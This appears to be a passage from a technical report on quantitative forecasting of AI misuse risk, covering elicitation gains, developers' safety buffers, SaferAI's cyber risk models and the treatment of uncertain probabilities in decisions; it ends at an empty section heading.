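Every run with today's method has g = 0, so the results contain no information about g. They can be informative about b only if the tester runs the system at several budgets. With the same prior for g, the folded estimate is 14% if b is 1 and 31% if b is 2, so after the first thousand runs at one budget, a tester would learn more by testing at other budgets.

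### Shifts, steeper slopes and higher ceilings

A new method might also make each increase in effort more productive, which raises b, or solve tasks that were impossible at any budget, which raises the ceiling. In the table, today's curve levels off at 25%. Each change is sized so that all three new methods reach 13% at the usual budget.

| Method | A tenth of the usual budget | Usual budget | Ten times | A hundred times |
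|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.3% | 5% | 13% | 21% |
| Shift by one power of ten | 5% | 13% | 21% | 24% |
| Slope twice as steep | 1.3% | 13% | 24% | 25% |
| Ceiling raised to 66% | 3.5% | 13% | 35% | 55% |

To tell a shift, a steeper slope and a higher ceiling apart, a tester has to run both methods on the same tasks at three or more budgets. If the curve has shifted, the new method needs a tenth of the old effort to reach any given success rate. If the slope is steeper, the reduction in effort grows with the budget. If the ceiling is higher, the new method succeeds 2.6 times as often at every budget. Large budgets are best for detecting a higher ceiling, but small ones are better for separating a shift from a steeper slope. At a tenth of the usual budget, 300 runs would produce about 15 successes after a shift and about 4 with a steeper slope.

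Results on individual tasks can also help distinguish a shift in the curve from a higher ceiling. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* divides the improvement between generations of models into reach (how many tasks a model solves in at least two runs), efficiency (how few tokens it needs for those tasks) and reliability (how often it solves them). A pure shift should mainly improve efficiency, while a higher ceiling should mainly improve reach. Newer models had significantly greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, but were significantly more efficient on only four. This suggests that a shift alone doesn't explain the improvement, although the analysis compared models rather than elicitation methods. A task may also come within reach under a fixed token limit only because it now needs fewer tokens.

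Some methods clearly don't fit the shift model. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several independent answers solved 80% of them, while a loop in which the model revised its work after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the independent answers solved 78% and the loop solved 93%. The two curves cross, which no single value of g can produce.

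The slope may not be constant either. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. The solutions kept improving, but beyond some point each tenfold increase in tokens improved them less. Where the slope falls like this, a forecaster who measures b at small budgets and applies it at large ones will overestimate the effect of a given g.

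The shift model is therefore safest for modest gains near a budget that testers have measured. It has only one unknown, which is an advantage, but even that one is hard to estimate.

### Compute-equivalent gains

The first systematic attempt to put many methods on one scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computing power C scores p without the method and p* with it, and a model without the method would need training compute C′ to score p*. The *compute-equivalent gain* is then

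C′/C.

The table gives some of their estimates, which they took from other researchers' published results.

| Method | Type of test | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Facts, mathematics and dates | over 20 | unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Language understanding | over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | over 9 | 10 times |
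| An agent that searches over possible actions | Programming | over 10 | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | over 26 | 200 times |

Most of the methods had gains above 5 (0.7 in powers of ten), and many had gains above 20 (1.3). These figures don't directly justify a prior with a mean of 1, because they are gains in training compute, while g is in effort at the time of use. A method that uses 200 times as much compute per answer (last column) also moves the attacker far to the right on the effort axis, so its g could be close to zero or even negative.

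One of the examples, AlphaCode, gives a rough conversion between attempts and training compute. This 2022 system wrote many programs for each contest problem and submitted a selection. A small version that wrote a thousand times as many programs outperformed a version trained with about 100 times as much compute, so three powers of ten in attempts were worth at least two in training compute. At that rate, a compute-equivalent gain of 10 corresponds to a g of at most 1.5, although a single benchmark from 2022 is weak evidence for today's agents.

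A later estimate, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), covers the gain from training models to reason at length before answering. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's models and calculated how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successors. For these models and a similar pair from Anthropic, the gain was a factor of around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. In the Anthropic case, about half of the gain, measured in powers of ten, came from longer reasoning at the time of use. A forecaster who already counts longer reasoning as effort should leave that half out of g. Lowering the mean of g from 1 to 0.5 in this way, with the same standard deviation, reduces the folded estimate in the worked case from 21% to 12%.

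Researchers have also measured compute-equivalent gains in controlled experiments, though for training algorithms rather than elicitation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* used a small version of GPT-2 and distinguished algorithms that help at every size from those whose benefit depends on scale. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, two scale-dependent innovations account for 91% of the total gain when extrapolated to the largest models of 2025. If elicitation methods behave similarly, gains measured on small or old models could be badly wrong for the next generation of models. Davidson and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023 with step-by-step reasoning, which helped larger models more.

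### Retests of older models

Testing an existing model with a newer method gives more direct evidence, because the result can be expressed in units of effort. If the old method has success rate p₀ at effort E₀, and the new one has success rate p₁ at effort E₁, then

g = [logit(p₁) − logit(p₀)]/b + log₁₀(E₀/E₁),

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. Take GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, with about a sixth as many output tokens. If these scores were success rates and b were 1.5, the higher score would contribute 0.9 to g and the saving in tokens another 0.8, for a total of 1.7. This is only an illustration, since the scores are not success rates and nobody has measured b for these settings.

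Other changes of method produce much smaller gains. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) changed one instruction, about when an agent should hand back control, which raised average ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points and costs by 2% to 52%. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can train other language models, found that models usually did better with their developer's own agent software than with an open-source alternative. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 17.1% with Anthropic's software and 17.3% with the alternative, so g was about zero.

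It is unclear whether these gains are shrinking as models improve. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR result in which elicitation made a much larger difference than the model version. But *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding planners, search procedures or teams of agents to a capable coding agent helped little and often did harm. Its explanation is that training now supplies what scaffolding used to add. By contrast, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a preregistered comparison of three scaffolds and five models, found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder of two sets of tasks for general-purpose assistants. That model's scores differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. Because the evidence is mixed, a forecaster should keep the prior wide rather than assume a trend.

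A few retests can't narrow the prior much. Suppose the gains from five past methods average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If such gains are roughly normal, the 90% range for a sixth method's gain is −0.3 to 1.5, which in the worked case means a success rate between 3% and 35%. More runs of each old method would reduce the noise in the five figures, but learning how much gains vary between methods would require testing more methods.

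Expert judgement can cover developments that no retest includes, such as a training technique that is only starting to spread. Experts probably know more about methods than about any particular attack, so it makes sense to ask them for a range for g and calculate the success rates from it. Asking them first about past methods with known gains would show whether their ranges are too narrow. But their judgement isn't independent evidence if they rely on the same published successes.

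### Safety margins in developers' frameworks

A developer can allow for future gains by acting before a model reaches the level it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this margin a *safety buffer*, and developers can calculate its size with the shift model.

Suppose the danger line is a 50% success rate, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance that a new method takes the model past it. Under the worked prior, g has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.82, and a g of 1.82 adds 2.73 to the log-odds, so the developer would have to act when today's method reaches 6%. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, counted a task as passed at a 10% success rate, and a threshold as met when the model passed at least half the tasks. Under the same prior, a task at 10% today has an 18% chance of exceeding 50% with the new method.

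Later versions expressed the margin in words and time. In one, Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible enhancements. This wording leaves out the largest values of g and any methods that an attacker keeps private. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, reports that the company would repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months (previously three) of accumulated enhancements. The prior for g should also state the period it covers, since attackers with a copy of the weights can keep trying new methods for years.

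The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, and says that Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold for automating AI research includes numbers, such as a doubling of the rate of progress, but no threshold includes a figure for expected elicitation gains. The industry-wide recommendations for novel chemical and biological weapons cover attackers who modify stolen weights, but leave developers to argue how much those modifications would add.

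Other documents are similarly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for how it factors later enhancements into its assessments. That developer's framework mentions a safety buffer, but the graders wanted to see which enhancements the developer had tried and what forecasts supported the buffer's size. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says there will always be some way to improve a model's result, and that the right amount of elicitation effort is an open question. It describes exceeding a likely attacker's effort as probably too cautious.

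A developer has to assume some value of g, because leaving no buffer amounts to assuming that g is zero. If the developer published the assumed gain and the period it covers, other people could check it later by retesting the model.

### Why past gains are a biased guide

Published methods are a selected sample, because researchers rarely write papers about prompts that did nothing. Suppose the gains from all methods tried have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and only those above 0.5 are published. The published gains will average 0.8, four times the true mean. Davidson and colleagues add that researchers may choose benchmarks on which their method does especially well, and that a high compute-equivalent gain can mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark.

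This selection is less of a problem for forecasts of misuse than it first appears, because attackers read the same papers and can also start from the methods that worked. The choice of flattering benchmarks remains a problem, because an attacker's target won't have been picked to suit the method.

A second bias comes from adding up gains that overlap. If two methods each have a g of 1, using both gives 2 only if they fix different weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues suspect that gains usually combine to less than their sum, but found few studies that tested methods both separately and together. When AlphaCode's developers added six techniques to a model one after another, the share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the steps lowered it slightly.

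Gains also vary greatly between tasks. When researchers trained a Google model on cleaner scientific text and chose each answer by a vote among several attempts, the estimated compute-equivalent gain was 6 on school mathematics and 1.2 million on competition mathematics. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and doubt that their formula fits. Even so, an average over benchmarks would be a poor guide to the gain on either test. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. A prior for one attack should therefore be wider than a prior for an average over many tasks.

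The most important bias favours the attacker, because an attacker can choose among methods, as Wei and colleagues stress. If ten methods have independent gains drawn from the worked prior, the largest gain averages 1.77, compared with 1 for a single method. A gain of 1.77 raises a 5% success rate to 43%. If the gains have a correlation of 0.5, the largest averages 1.54, which raises the success rate to 35%.

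But trying ten methods at full budget against the target takes ten times the effort, a full power of ten, while the best of the ten adds only 0.77 to the average gain. Searching for the best method is worthwhile mainly for attackers who can compare methods on practice targets that take little effort, or who can use the winner against many victims. A forecaster considering such attackers should define g as the gain from the best method they are likely to find. Adding a correction for the choice of method would then count the same advantage twice.

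### Scenarios without probabilities

Because the evidence is so weak, some forecasters may prefer not to assign probabilities to g. They can instead calculate the success rate for a few assumed values of g. In the worked case, success at the attacker's budget is 5% with no gain, 19% with a gain of one power of ten, and 51% with a gain of two. This shows readers how much the result depends on elicitation, and forecasters don't have to defend a normal distribution based on a handful of old methods.

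Scenarios without probabilities are a problem when someone has to act. Suppose a defence costs a quarter of the loss it would prevent, so it is worth buying if the chance of a successful attack is above 25%. The three scenarios alone can't settle whether to buy it, because it is worthwhile only in the last one. Either choice implies a judgement about whether that scenario is likely enough to justify the expense, even if the defender never writes down a number. The choice of scenarios can also affect the decision, since leaving out the gain of two powers of ten would make the defence look like a waste of money.

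Break-even probabilities avoid some of this. If the gain will be either tenfold or a hundredfold, the defence is worth buying when the hundredfold gain has a probability of at least 18%. The defender then only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 18%.

Another compromise is to report the result for several priors. If the mean of g is between 0.5 and 1.5, with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the folded estimate ranges from 12% to 35%. That range includes the break-even point of 25%, so the decision depends on the choice of prior. A few retests of older models could therefore help this defender more than another thousand runs of today's method.

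## How published AI risk models handle chance and ignorance

A forecast of a year of attacks has to combine uncertainty about the success rate with the luck of each attempt. Forecasters usually do this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for the uncertain quantities thousands of times and records the results. The forecast depends on whether the simulation mixes the two kinds of uncertainty or nests one inside the other.

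### Simulation in two loops

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year with the same AI system. There is a 90% chance that the success rate per attempt is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%, perhaps because someone finds a much better elicitation method. The mean rate is 0.109%.

In a two-loop simulation, the outer loop draws one value for each thing the forecaster doesn't know that stays the same all year. These can include the success rate, the gain from a new method and the functional form of the success-versus-effort curve. The inner loop keeps those values and simulates many years, letting each attempt succeed or fail by chance. The simulated years give one *risk curve*, which shows the probability of at least n successes for every n. The outer loop then draws again, and the inner loop produces another curve.

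In the example, a thousand outer draws give about 900 copies of one curve and 100 copies of another.

| Successes in the year | Curve at 0.01% | Curve at 1% | Weighted average of the curves | Mean rate of 0.109% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 19% | 66% |
| At least 2 | 0.5% | almost 100% | 10% | 30% |
| At least 5 | under 1 in 10 million | 97% | 9.7% | 0.5% |
| At least 10 | practically 0 | 54% | 5.4% | under 1 in a million |

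Using the mean rate instead of the full distribution of rates overstates the chance of at least one success in a year more than threefold, because that chance levels off as the rate rises. It also understates the chance of a very bad year, giving a 0.5% chance of five or more successes instead of 9.7%. Both methods put the chance of three or more successes at about 10%. They also give the same expected number of successes, 1.09, so either works for someone who needs only the average yearly loss.

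The inner loop often needs no simulation, because the binomial formula gives each curve directly if the attempts are independent once the rate is fixed. Deciding what belongs in the outer loop is harder. Suppose the 1,000 attempts come from 100 groups making ten each, and each group independently has a 10% chance of finding the better method. The chance of at least one success is then 65%, and the chance of five or more is 0.7%, close to the results for the mean rate. The 19% and 9.7% apply if either all the groups get the method or none do, as might happen if someone published it.

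### SaferAI's cyber models

The most detailed published models come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 it released a general method, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and nine applications, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each one estimates

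expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, such as gaining access or moving through the network.

The modellers represent AI capability with two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 security tasks. Experts imagine that a given task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, where solving means succeeding more than nine times in ten. They then estimate each factor for attackers who have that system. The modellers can use any real system's benchmark results to look up the matching estimates. For their "state of the art" setting, as of October 2025, they used scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

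Effort appears only as the number of attempts per actor per year. The experts' question includes no budget of tokens or money for each attempt. A task that a system solves one time in ten counts as too hard for it, although an attacker with 20 independent tries would have an 88% chance of solving it. An expert could allow for repeated tries, but two experts who assumed different budgets would give different answers to the same question. The nine scenarios also define capability by what a system completes in a single-sample test. This is a looser standard than success nine times in ten, since a system with a 50% success rate passes such a test half the time.

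The simulation has one loop. In each draw, it picks a value for every factor from the experts' distributions and multiplies the values, without simulating whether individual attacks succeed. In a footnote, Murray and colleagues say the two-loop method is a possible extension that they left out to keep the model simple and easy to interpret. They told their experts to give intervals for the mean of each factor, excluding the variation from one attack to another. The published spread therefore describes uncertainty about the *average* annual loss.

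Using only a single loop limits the claims a model's results can support. The paper gives two examples of claims that risk models could provide. A single loop can support a claim of 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, but estimating the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount also requires an inner loop. In the 1,000-attempt example, with damage of $1 million per success, a single loop gives a 10% chance that expected damage is at least $1 million, while the chance that actual damage reaches $1 million is 19%. For $15 million, the single loop gives zero, while the chance that actual damage reaches that amount is 0.8%.

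A model without an inner loop leaves out a smaller share of the variance when there are more attempts. In the example, ignorance about the rate accounts for 89% of the variance in the yearly number of successes at 1,000 attempts, but 8% at ten. Such a model is therefore better suited to mass phishing than to rare state operations, and SaferAI's scenarios include both.

Leaving out chance can be a serious omission even when attacks are common, because damage varies between attacks. Suppose 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion. With ten successes a year, the expected loss is $110 million, but about 90% of years would cost $10 million and the rest more than $1 billion. A forecaster who reported only uncertainty about the expected loss, and knew that figure exactly, would report no spread. Murray and colleagues expect damage to have this kind of heavy tail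 and recommend modelling it separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss to an expected value.

### Which unknowns the SaferAI models share

Each draw applies one success probability to every actor and attempt in the simulated year, so uncertainty about that probability is shared across actors. All the factors within a draw also come from the same expert, which preserves disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert gives each of an attack's four steps a 30% chance of success and another gives each step 70%. Choosing one expert at random for the whole attack gives an average chance of success of 12%, while choosing an expert at random for each step gives 6%.

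The simulation doesn't treat an expert's own doubts this way. An expert may be unsure whether skill at benchmark tasks carries over to real networks, which would raise or lower the estimates for several steps together, but the simulation draws each step separately from that expert's distributions. Murray and colleagues also say that more actors would probably attempt an attack as it became easier, and that they don't model this link. Suppose two cases are equally likely: 100 single attempts with a 1% success rate, or 300 with a 5% success rate. The expected number of successes is 8, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 6, so ignoring the link makes even the expected loss too low in this example.

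The largest shared unknown is whether the benchmark result reflects what the system can do. Both settings in the cyber report fix that result, but the network could accept a distribution over possible results instead, so a forecaster could put a prior on elicitation gains without rebuilding the model. If a better elicitation method raised each of the four factors by half, the expected loss would be about five times as high. Murray and colleagues expect that once modellers represent under-elicitation, its estimated probability will matter more than any other parameter, because under-elicitation would cause underestimates in all the scenarios at once.

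When any one of several techniques is enough for an attacker to succeed at a step, modellers can add a "leak", the probability that the attacker succeeds by a route nobody listed. The SaferAI models also leave out this possibility, setting the leak to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes give a 5% chance of success, an independent leak of 3% would raise the chance at that step to nearly 8%.

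### What the experts' intervals are worth

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate uplift in the other eight scenarios, prompting it to answer as five different experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

On the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, their probabilities for individual steps differed by only 6% on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers differed much more, with the simulated experts' estimates up to 70% lower. When multiplied through the model, these differences could make the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, so the published spread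 for the other eight scenarios is probably too narrow, even as a description of what human experts believe.

In these models, changing the experts' intervals can also change the average. For quantities, the modellers use a distribution with lowest value a, most likely value m, highest value b and mean (a + 4m + b)/6. With a most likely value of 100 attackers, a range from 10 to 1,000 gives a mean of 235, while a range from 50 to 200 gives 108. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts who thought current AI would hinder attackers, and partly to the experts' intervals becoming narrower and more symmetric. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

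The report also measures how much each of the four factors contributes to the uncertainty in total risk, and finds that none dominates. That calculation covers only the unknowns inside the model, so it can't show how much uncertainty comes from the fixed benchmark result or the zero leak.

### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader use of Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that feed into it. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but each follows one kind of attack. This Berkeley proposal aims to combine many influences, including defences, into the probability that an AI system has crossed a threshold of unacceptable risk. The evidence on capability comes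 from benchmarks, expert testing and other evaluations.

The proposal offers a method, illustrated with phishing, and doesn't set a definitive threshold. Whether a finished network includes effort depends on the variables its builders choose. According to Jackson and colleagues' survey, the thresholds that AI companies have published seldom include it. The wording the survey lists for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gives no budget. The coding company Magic is an exception. Its threshold includes an attacker of undergraduate skill who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, though it doesn't quantify that chance.

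Arrows in the network determine which unknowns are shared. In the 1,000-attempt example, a variable for the yearly success rate would have two states, 0.01% and 1%, and would feed into every attempt. The network would then give the correct 19% chance of at least one success. Setting that variable to each state in turn would recover the two separate risk curves, so a network can replace both loops. A builder who left the variable out and entered the mean rate would get 66%, and the output would not show the mistake. Readers therefore learn little from a network's single probability unless they know which unknowns have their own variables.

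More variables also mean larger tables. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no inputs needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten inputs needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of them, because data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### Order-of-magnitude bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can give precise probabilities for unprecedented events. Under their framework, which is based on methods from nuclear power and aerospace, assessors place likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as one per order of magnitude, and document their evidence and assumptions. The results go into a report card covering all the assessed risks. Assessors examine several features of an AI system,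 including its capability, its specialist knowledge, and the tools and access it has.

Murray and colleagues quote the formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse).

The first factor works like a small outer loop, because the capability either exists for everyone or for no one. But treating it as a yes-or-no question loses information. In the 1,000-attempt example, an assessor might say that the capability exists only if the rate is 1%. If attempts are certain to happen, the formula then gives a 10% chance of at least one success. This omits the 9 percentage points contributed by the lower rate, which is small but not zero. The formula also has no separate term for effort, so an assessor has to include the number of attempts in the second or third factor.

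A band shows how precisely the assessor can judge a likelihood, but not how much of the uncertainty comes from chance. Wide bands can also hide one of the two errors caused by using a mean rate. The correct probability of at least one success is 19%, and using the mean rate gives 66%, but both fall within a band from 10% to 100%. The error would be visible for five or more successes, because the correct 9.7% and the mistaken 0.5% would fall in different bands.

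### What modellers consider unsolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models. Contributors to all three approaches helped write the paper.

Dependence between parameters is one of the main problems. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, yet most current models treat all the parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a companion to the SaferAI models, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also find that published work on quantifying risk tends to overlook dependence. But modelling each link adds parameters, and according to the workshop paper, the uncertainty in those parameters may defeat the purpose of adding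 them. A single shared variable for under-elicitation avoids much of this problem because it replaces many separate links with one cause.

Any set of scenarios covers only part of the possible harm, so many models may give only lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues consider such estimates useful for comparing defences but less suitable for deciding whether a system is safe enough, which requires an upper bound or a worst case. Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although real attackers and defenders adapt within days.

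Checking the forecasts is the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. The workshop participants suggested checking parts of a model separately and testing how much its output changes when its inputs change. These tests can show that a model is fragile, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

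Jackson and colleagues favour building several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging their results. They cite weather forecasting, where forecasters weight models by predictive skill. However, AI risk modellers have almost no outcomes to score their models against, whereas weather forecasters can score theirs every day. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share an assumption. For example, ten models that all used the same benchmark score without adjusting it would all leave out the same elicitation gain.

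Two models may agree on which defence is best even if they disagree about total damage, and the workshop paper treats such agreement as encouraging. But mixing chance and ignorance can change the ranking. In the 1,000-attempt example, one defence halves the number of attempts, and another halves the probability that the 1% rate applies. With the shared rate, the second is better because it cuts the chance of five or more successes to 4.9%, while the first cuts it to 5.6%. With the mean rate, the first looks better.

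### Expert error and the error from merging

Modellers can reasonably defend using a single loop. Touzet and colleagues regard uncertainty about AI as largely epistemic, and human and simulated experts can disagree more than tenfold about the increase in risk. By comparison, using the mean rate in the 1,000-attempt example changes the chance of at least one success by a factor of only 3.5. Modellers can therefore argue for improving their estimates before refining the simulation.

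The argument holds for the expected annual loss, which doesn't depend on how the simulation handles chance. It fails for the probability of a bad year, because disagreement between experts is a shared unknown, and the error from merging grows with that disagreement. Suppose two equally credible experts give success rates that average 0.109%, and attackers again make 1,000 attempts. If one rate is 1.5 times the other, the correct probability of five or more successes is 0.6%, and using the mean rate gives 0.5%. If one rate is ten times the other, the correct probability is about 2.5%, five times what the mean rate gives. Poor expert estimates are therefore a reason to keep the shared unknown separate.

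The SaferAI models already do this for the success rate, and they already include the number of attempts. Adding an inner loop to simulate successes and failures would require no further expert judgement as long as attempts are independent once the rate is fixed. But modelling variation in damage would require experts to estimate how much losses differ between attacks, as well as the average loss. The defence is more persuasive there, since Murray and colleagues consider extreme losses difficult to judge by intuition, and a badly estimated tail could add more error than it removes.

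## Whether to fold uncertain probabilities into one number before deciding

A risk model can keep chance and ignorance separate, but its user still has to make one decision. Suppose a developer is considering two AI systems for release. The *known system* has exactly a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The *uncertain system* has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes its yearly risk 10%, and it poses no risk without the flaw. Folding these probabilities into one number gives the uncertain system a mean yearly risk of 1% as well. Theorists disagree about whether the developer needs more than that number to decide.

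### The case for a single number

If an action costs L₁ when a disaster happens and L₀ when it doesn't, its expected loss at a known probability p is pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀. Averaging over the possible values of p gives

E[p]L₁ + (1 − E[p])L₀,

so the spread of p drops out and only its mean matters. Suppose a year of use brings benefits of $1.5 million and a disaster costs $100 million. Releasing either system for one year then has an expected net benefit of $0.5 million, and the developer has as much reason to release one as the other.

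Leonard Savage gave this reasoning its standard foundation in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if they assigned each event a single probability and chose the option with the highest expected utility. In his theory, doubt about a probability has no separate effect on a choice.

In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) used nuclear plant failures to explain when an uncertain probability can be folded into one number. He calls the uncertain quantity a "definitive number", the figure you would assign as the probability if you knew it. For a single occurrence with no further information to come, a consistent decision-maker must use the mean of that number's distribution. Howard rejects some analysts' suggestion to use the median instead. The uncertain system's median yearly risk is zero, so a developer who used the median would ignore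 the flaw.

Two papers from the 1980s, which went online in 2013, question whether a probability of a probability means anything. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, points out that whether or not a disaster happens, that one outcome can't show whether 1% was the right probability. He accepts that people trust some probabilities more than others. Following Bruno de Finetti, he explains this with *contingencies*, facts that may turn out either way and would change the probability. In de Finetti's example, a football fan hesitates to give the chance of a win because it depends on whether a star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players get a bonus. With Pearl's figures, the chance is 53% overall but ranges from 40% to 70% depending on those facts, a spread that an ordinary model of the match already contains.

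Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) similarly shows that a joint distribution over ordinary events can always replace probabilities of probabilities. For the uncertain system, the events are "the system has the flaw", which has a probability of 10%, and "a disaster happens", which has a probability of 10% if the system has the flaw.

### The case for keeping two levels

Safety engineers encountered this problem in practice. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) report that whenever analysts present a risk curve, someone asks how confident they are in it. Kaplan and Garrick agree that the question, taken literally, seems to have no answer, because the curve already expresses a state of confidence. They answer it by distinguishing frequency from probability. *Frequency* is the share of repeated trials, real or imaginary, that have a given outcome,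 while *probability* measures what someone knows.

Someone who has to give the chance of heads on the next toss of a coin needs only one number. Someone who has to predict the share of heads in 10,000 tosses needs a probability curve, p(φ), over the possible frequencies φ. That curve also answers the question about the next toss, since

P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ,

but the single number cannot be turned back into the curve. Kaplan and Garrick therefore present risk as a family of curves, each with a level of confidence attached. An analyst might be 90% confident, for example, that damage above some amount happens no more often than one of the curves indicates.

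This framework, *probability of frequency*, requires deciding what stays fixed when the trials repeat. If the uncertain system has its flaw in every imaginary trial or in none, the frequency of disaster is 10% or zero. If each trial builds the system afresh, with a new 10% chance of a flaw, the frequency is 1%, the same as for the known system. Pearl reports a similar warning from de Finetti, who noted that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread around the same probability. For a system that already exists, the sensible choice is to hold the flaw fixed.

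Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give a more practical reason to keep the levels apart. An analyst who treats a shared unknown as chance may overlook the dependence it creates. They illustrate this with multi-component systems and risks that build up over time.

Keeping two levels takes work, and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, asks when it is worth the cost. She distinguishes six levels of treatment, numbered from zero. Applied to the two AI systems, they would give these results:

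| Level | What the analyst reports | Known system | Uncertain system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether a hazard exists | yes | yes |
| 1 | The worst case | $100 million loss | $100 million loss |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound on the risk | 1% a year | 10% a year |
| 3 | A best estimate | 1% a year | no risk |
| 4 | One probability that combines chance and ignorance | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| 5 | A separate result for each possible state | 1% a year | 10% chance of 10% a year, otherwise none |

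A best estimate makes the uncertain system look safer than the known one, an upper bound makes it look ten times as dangerous, and a single probability makes the two look the same. Only level 5 has enough information to work out what happens over more than one year.

### Ten years at the same mean risk

Suppose the developer plans to run a system for ten years. The known system has a 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, chance of causing at least one disaster. The uncertain system has a 65% chance if it has the flaw and no chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance is 6.5%.

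| | Known system | Uncertain system |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster in the first year | 1% | 1% |
| At least one disaster in ten years | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| At least one disaster in a hundred years | 63% | 10% |
| Average number of disasters in ten years | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Disaster in year 10, after nine safe years | 1% | 0.4% |
| Disaster in year 2, after one in year 1 | 1% | 10% |

The gap over ten years is the same Jensen gap, with years in place of attempts. It would disappear if the system kept running after each disaster and every disaster cost another $100 million. The expected ten-year loss would then be $10 million for both systems, because the expected number of disasters is linear in the rate. The gap matters if the first disaster does most of the harm, or if people would shut the system down after it.

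Howard states that the chance of any given number of occurrences in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. For two years, the chance of at least one disaster is 2E[p] − E[p²], which is 1.99% for the known system and 1.90% for the uncertain one. He also shows that the failure of one nuclear plant can significantly raise the probability that a second plant in the same group will fail. For the uncertain system, a single disaster proves that the flaw exists and raises the next year's risk tenfold.

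### What a test is worth

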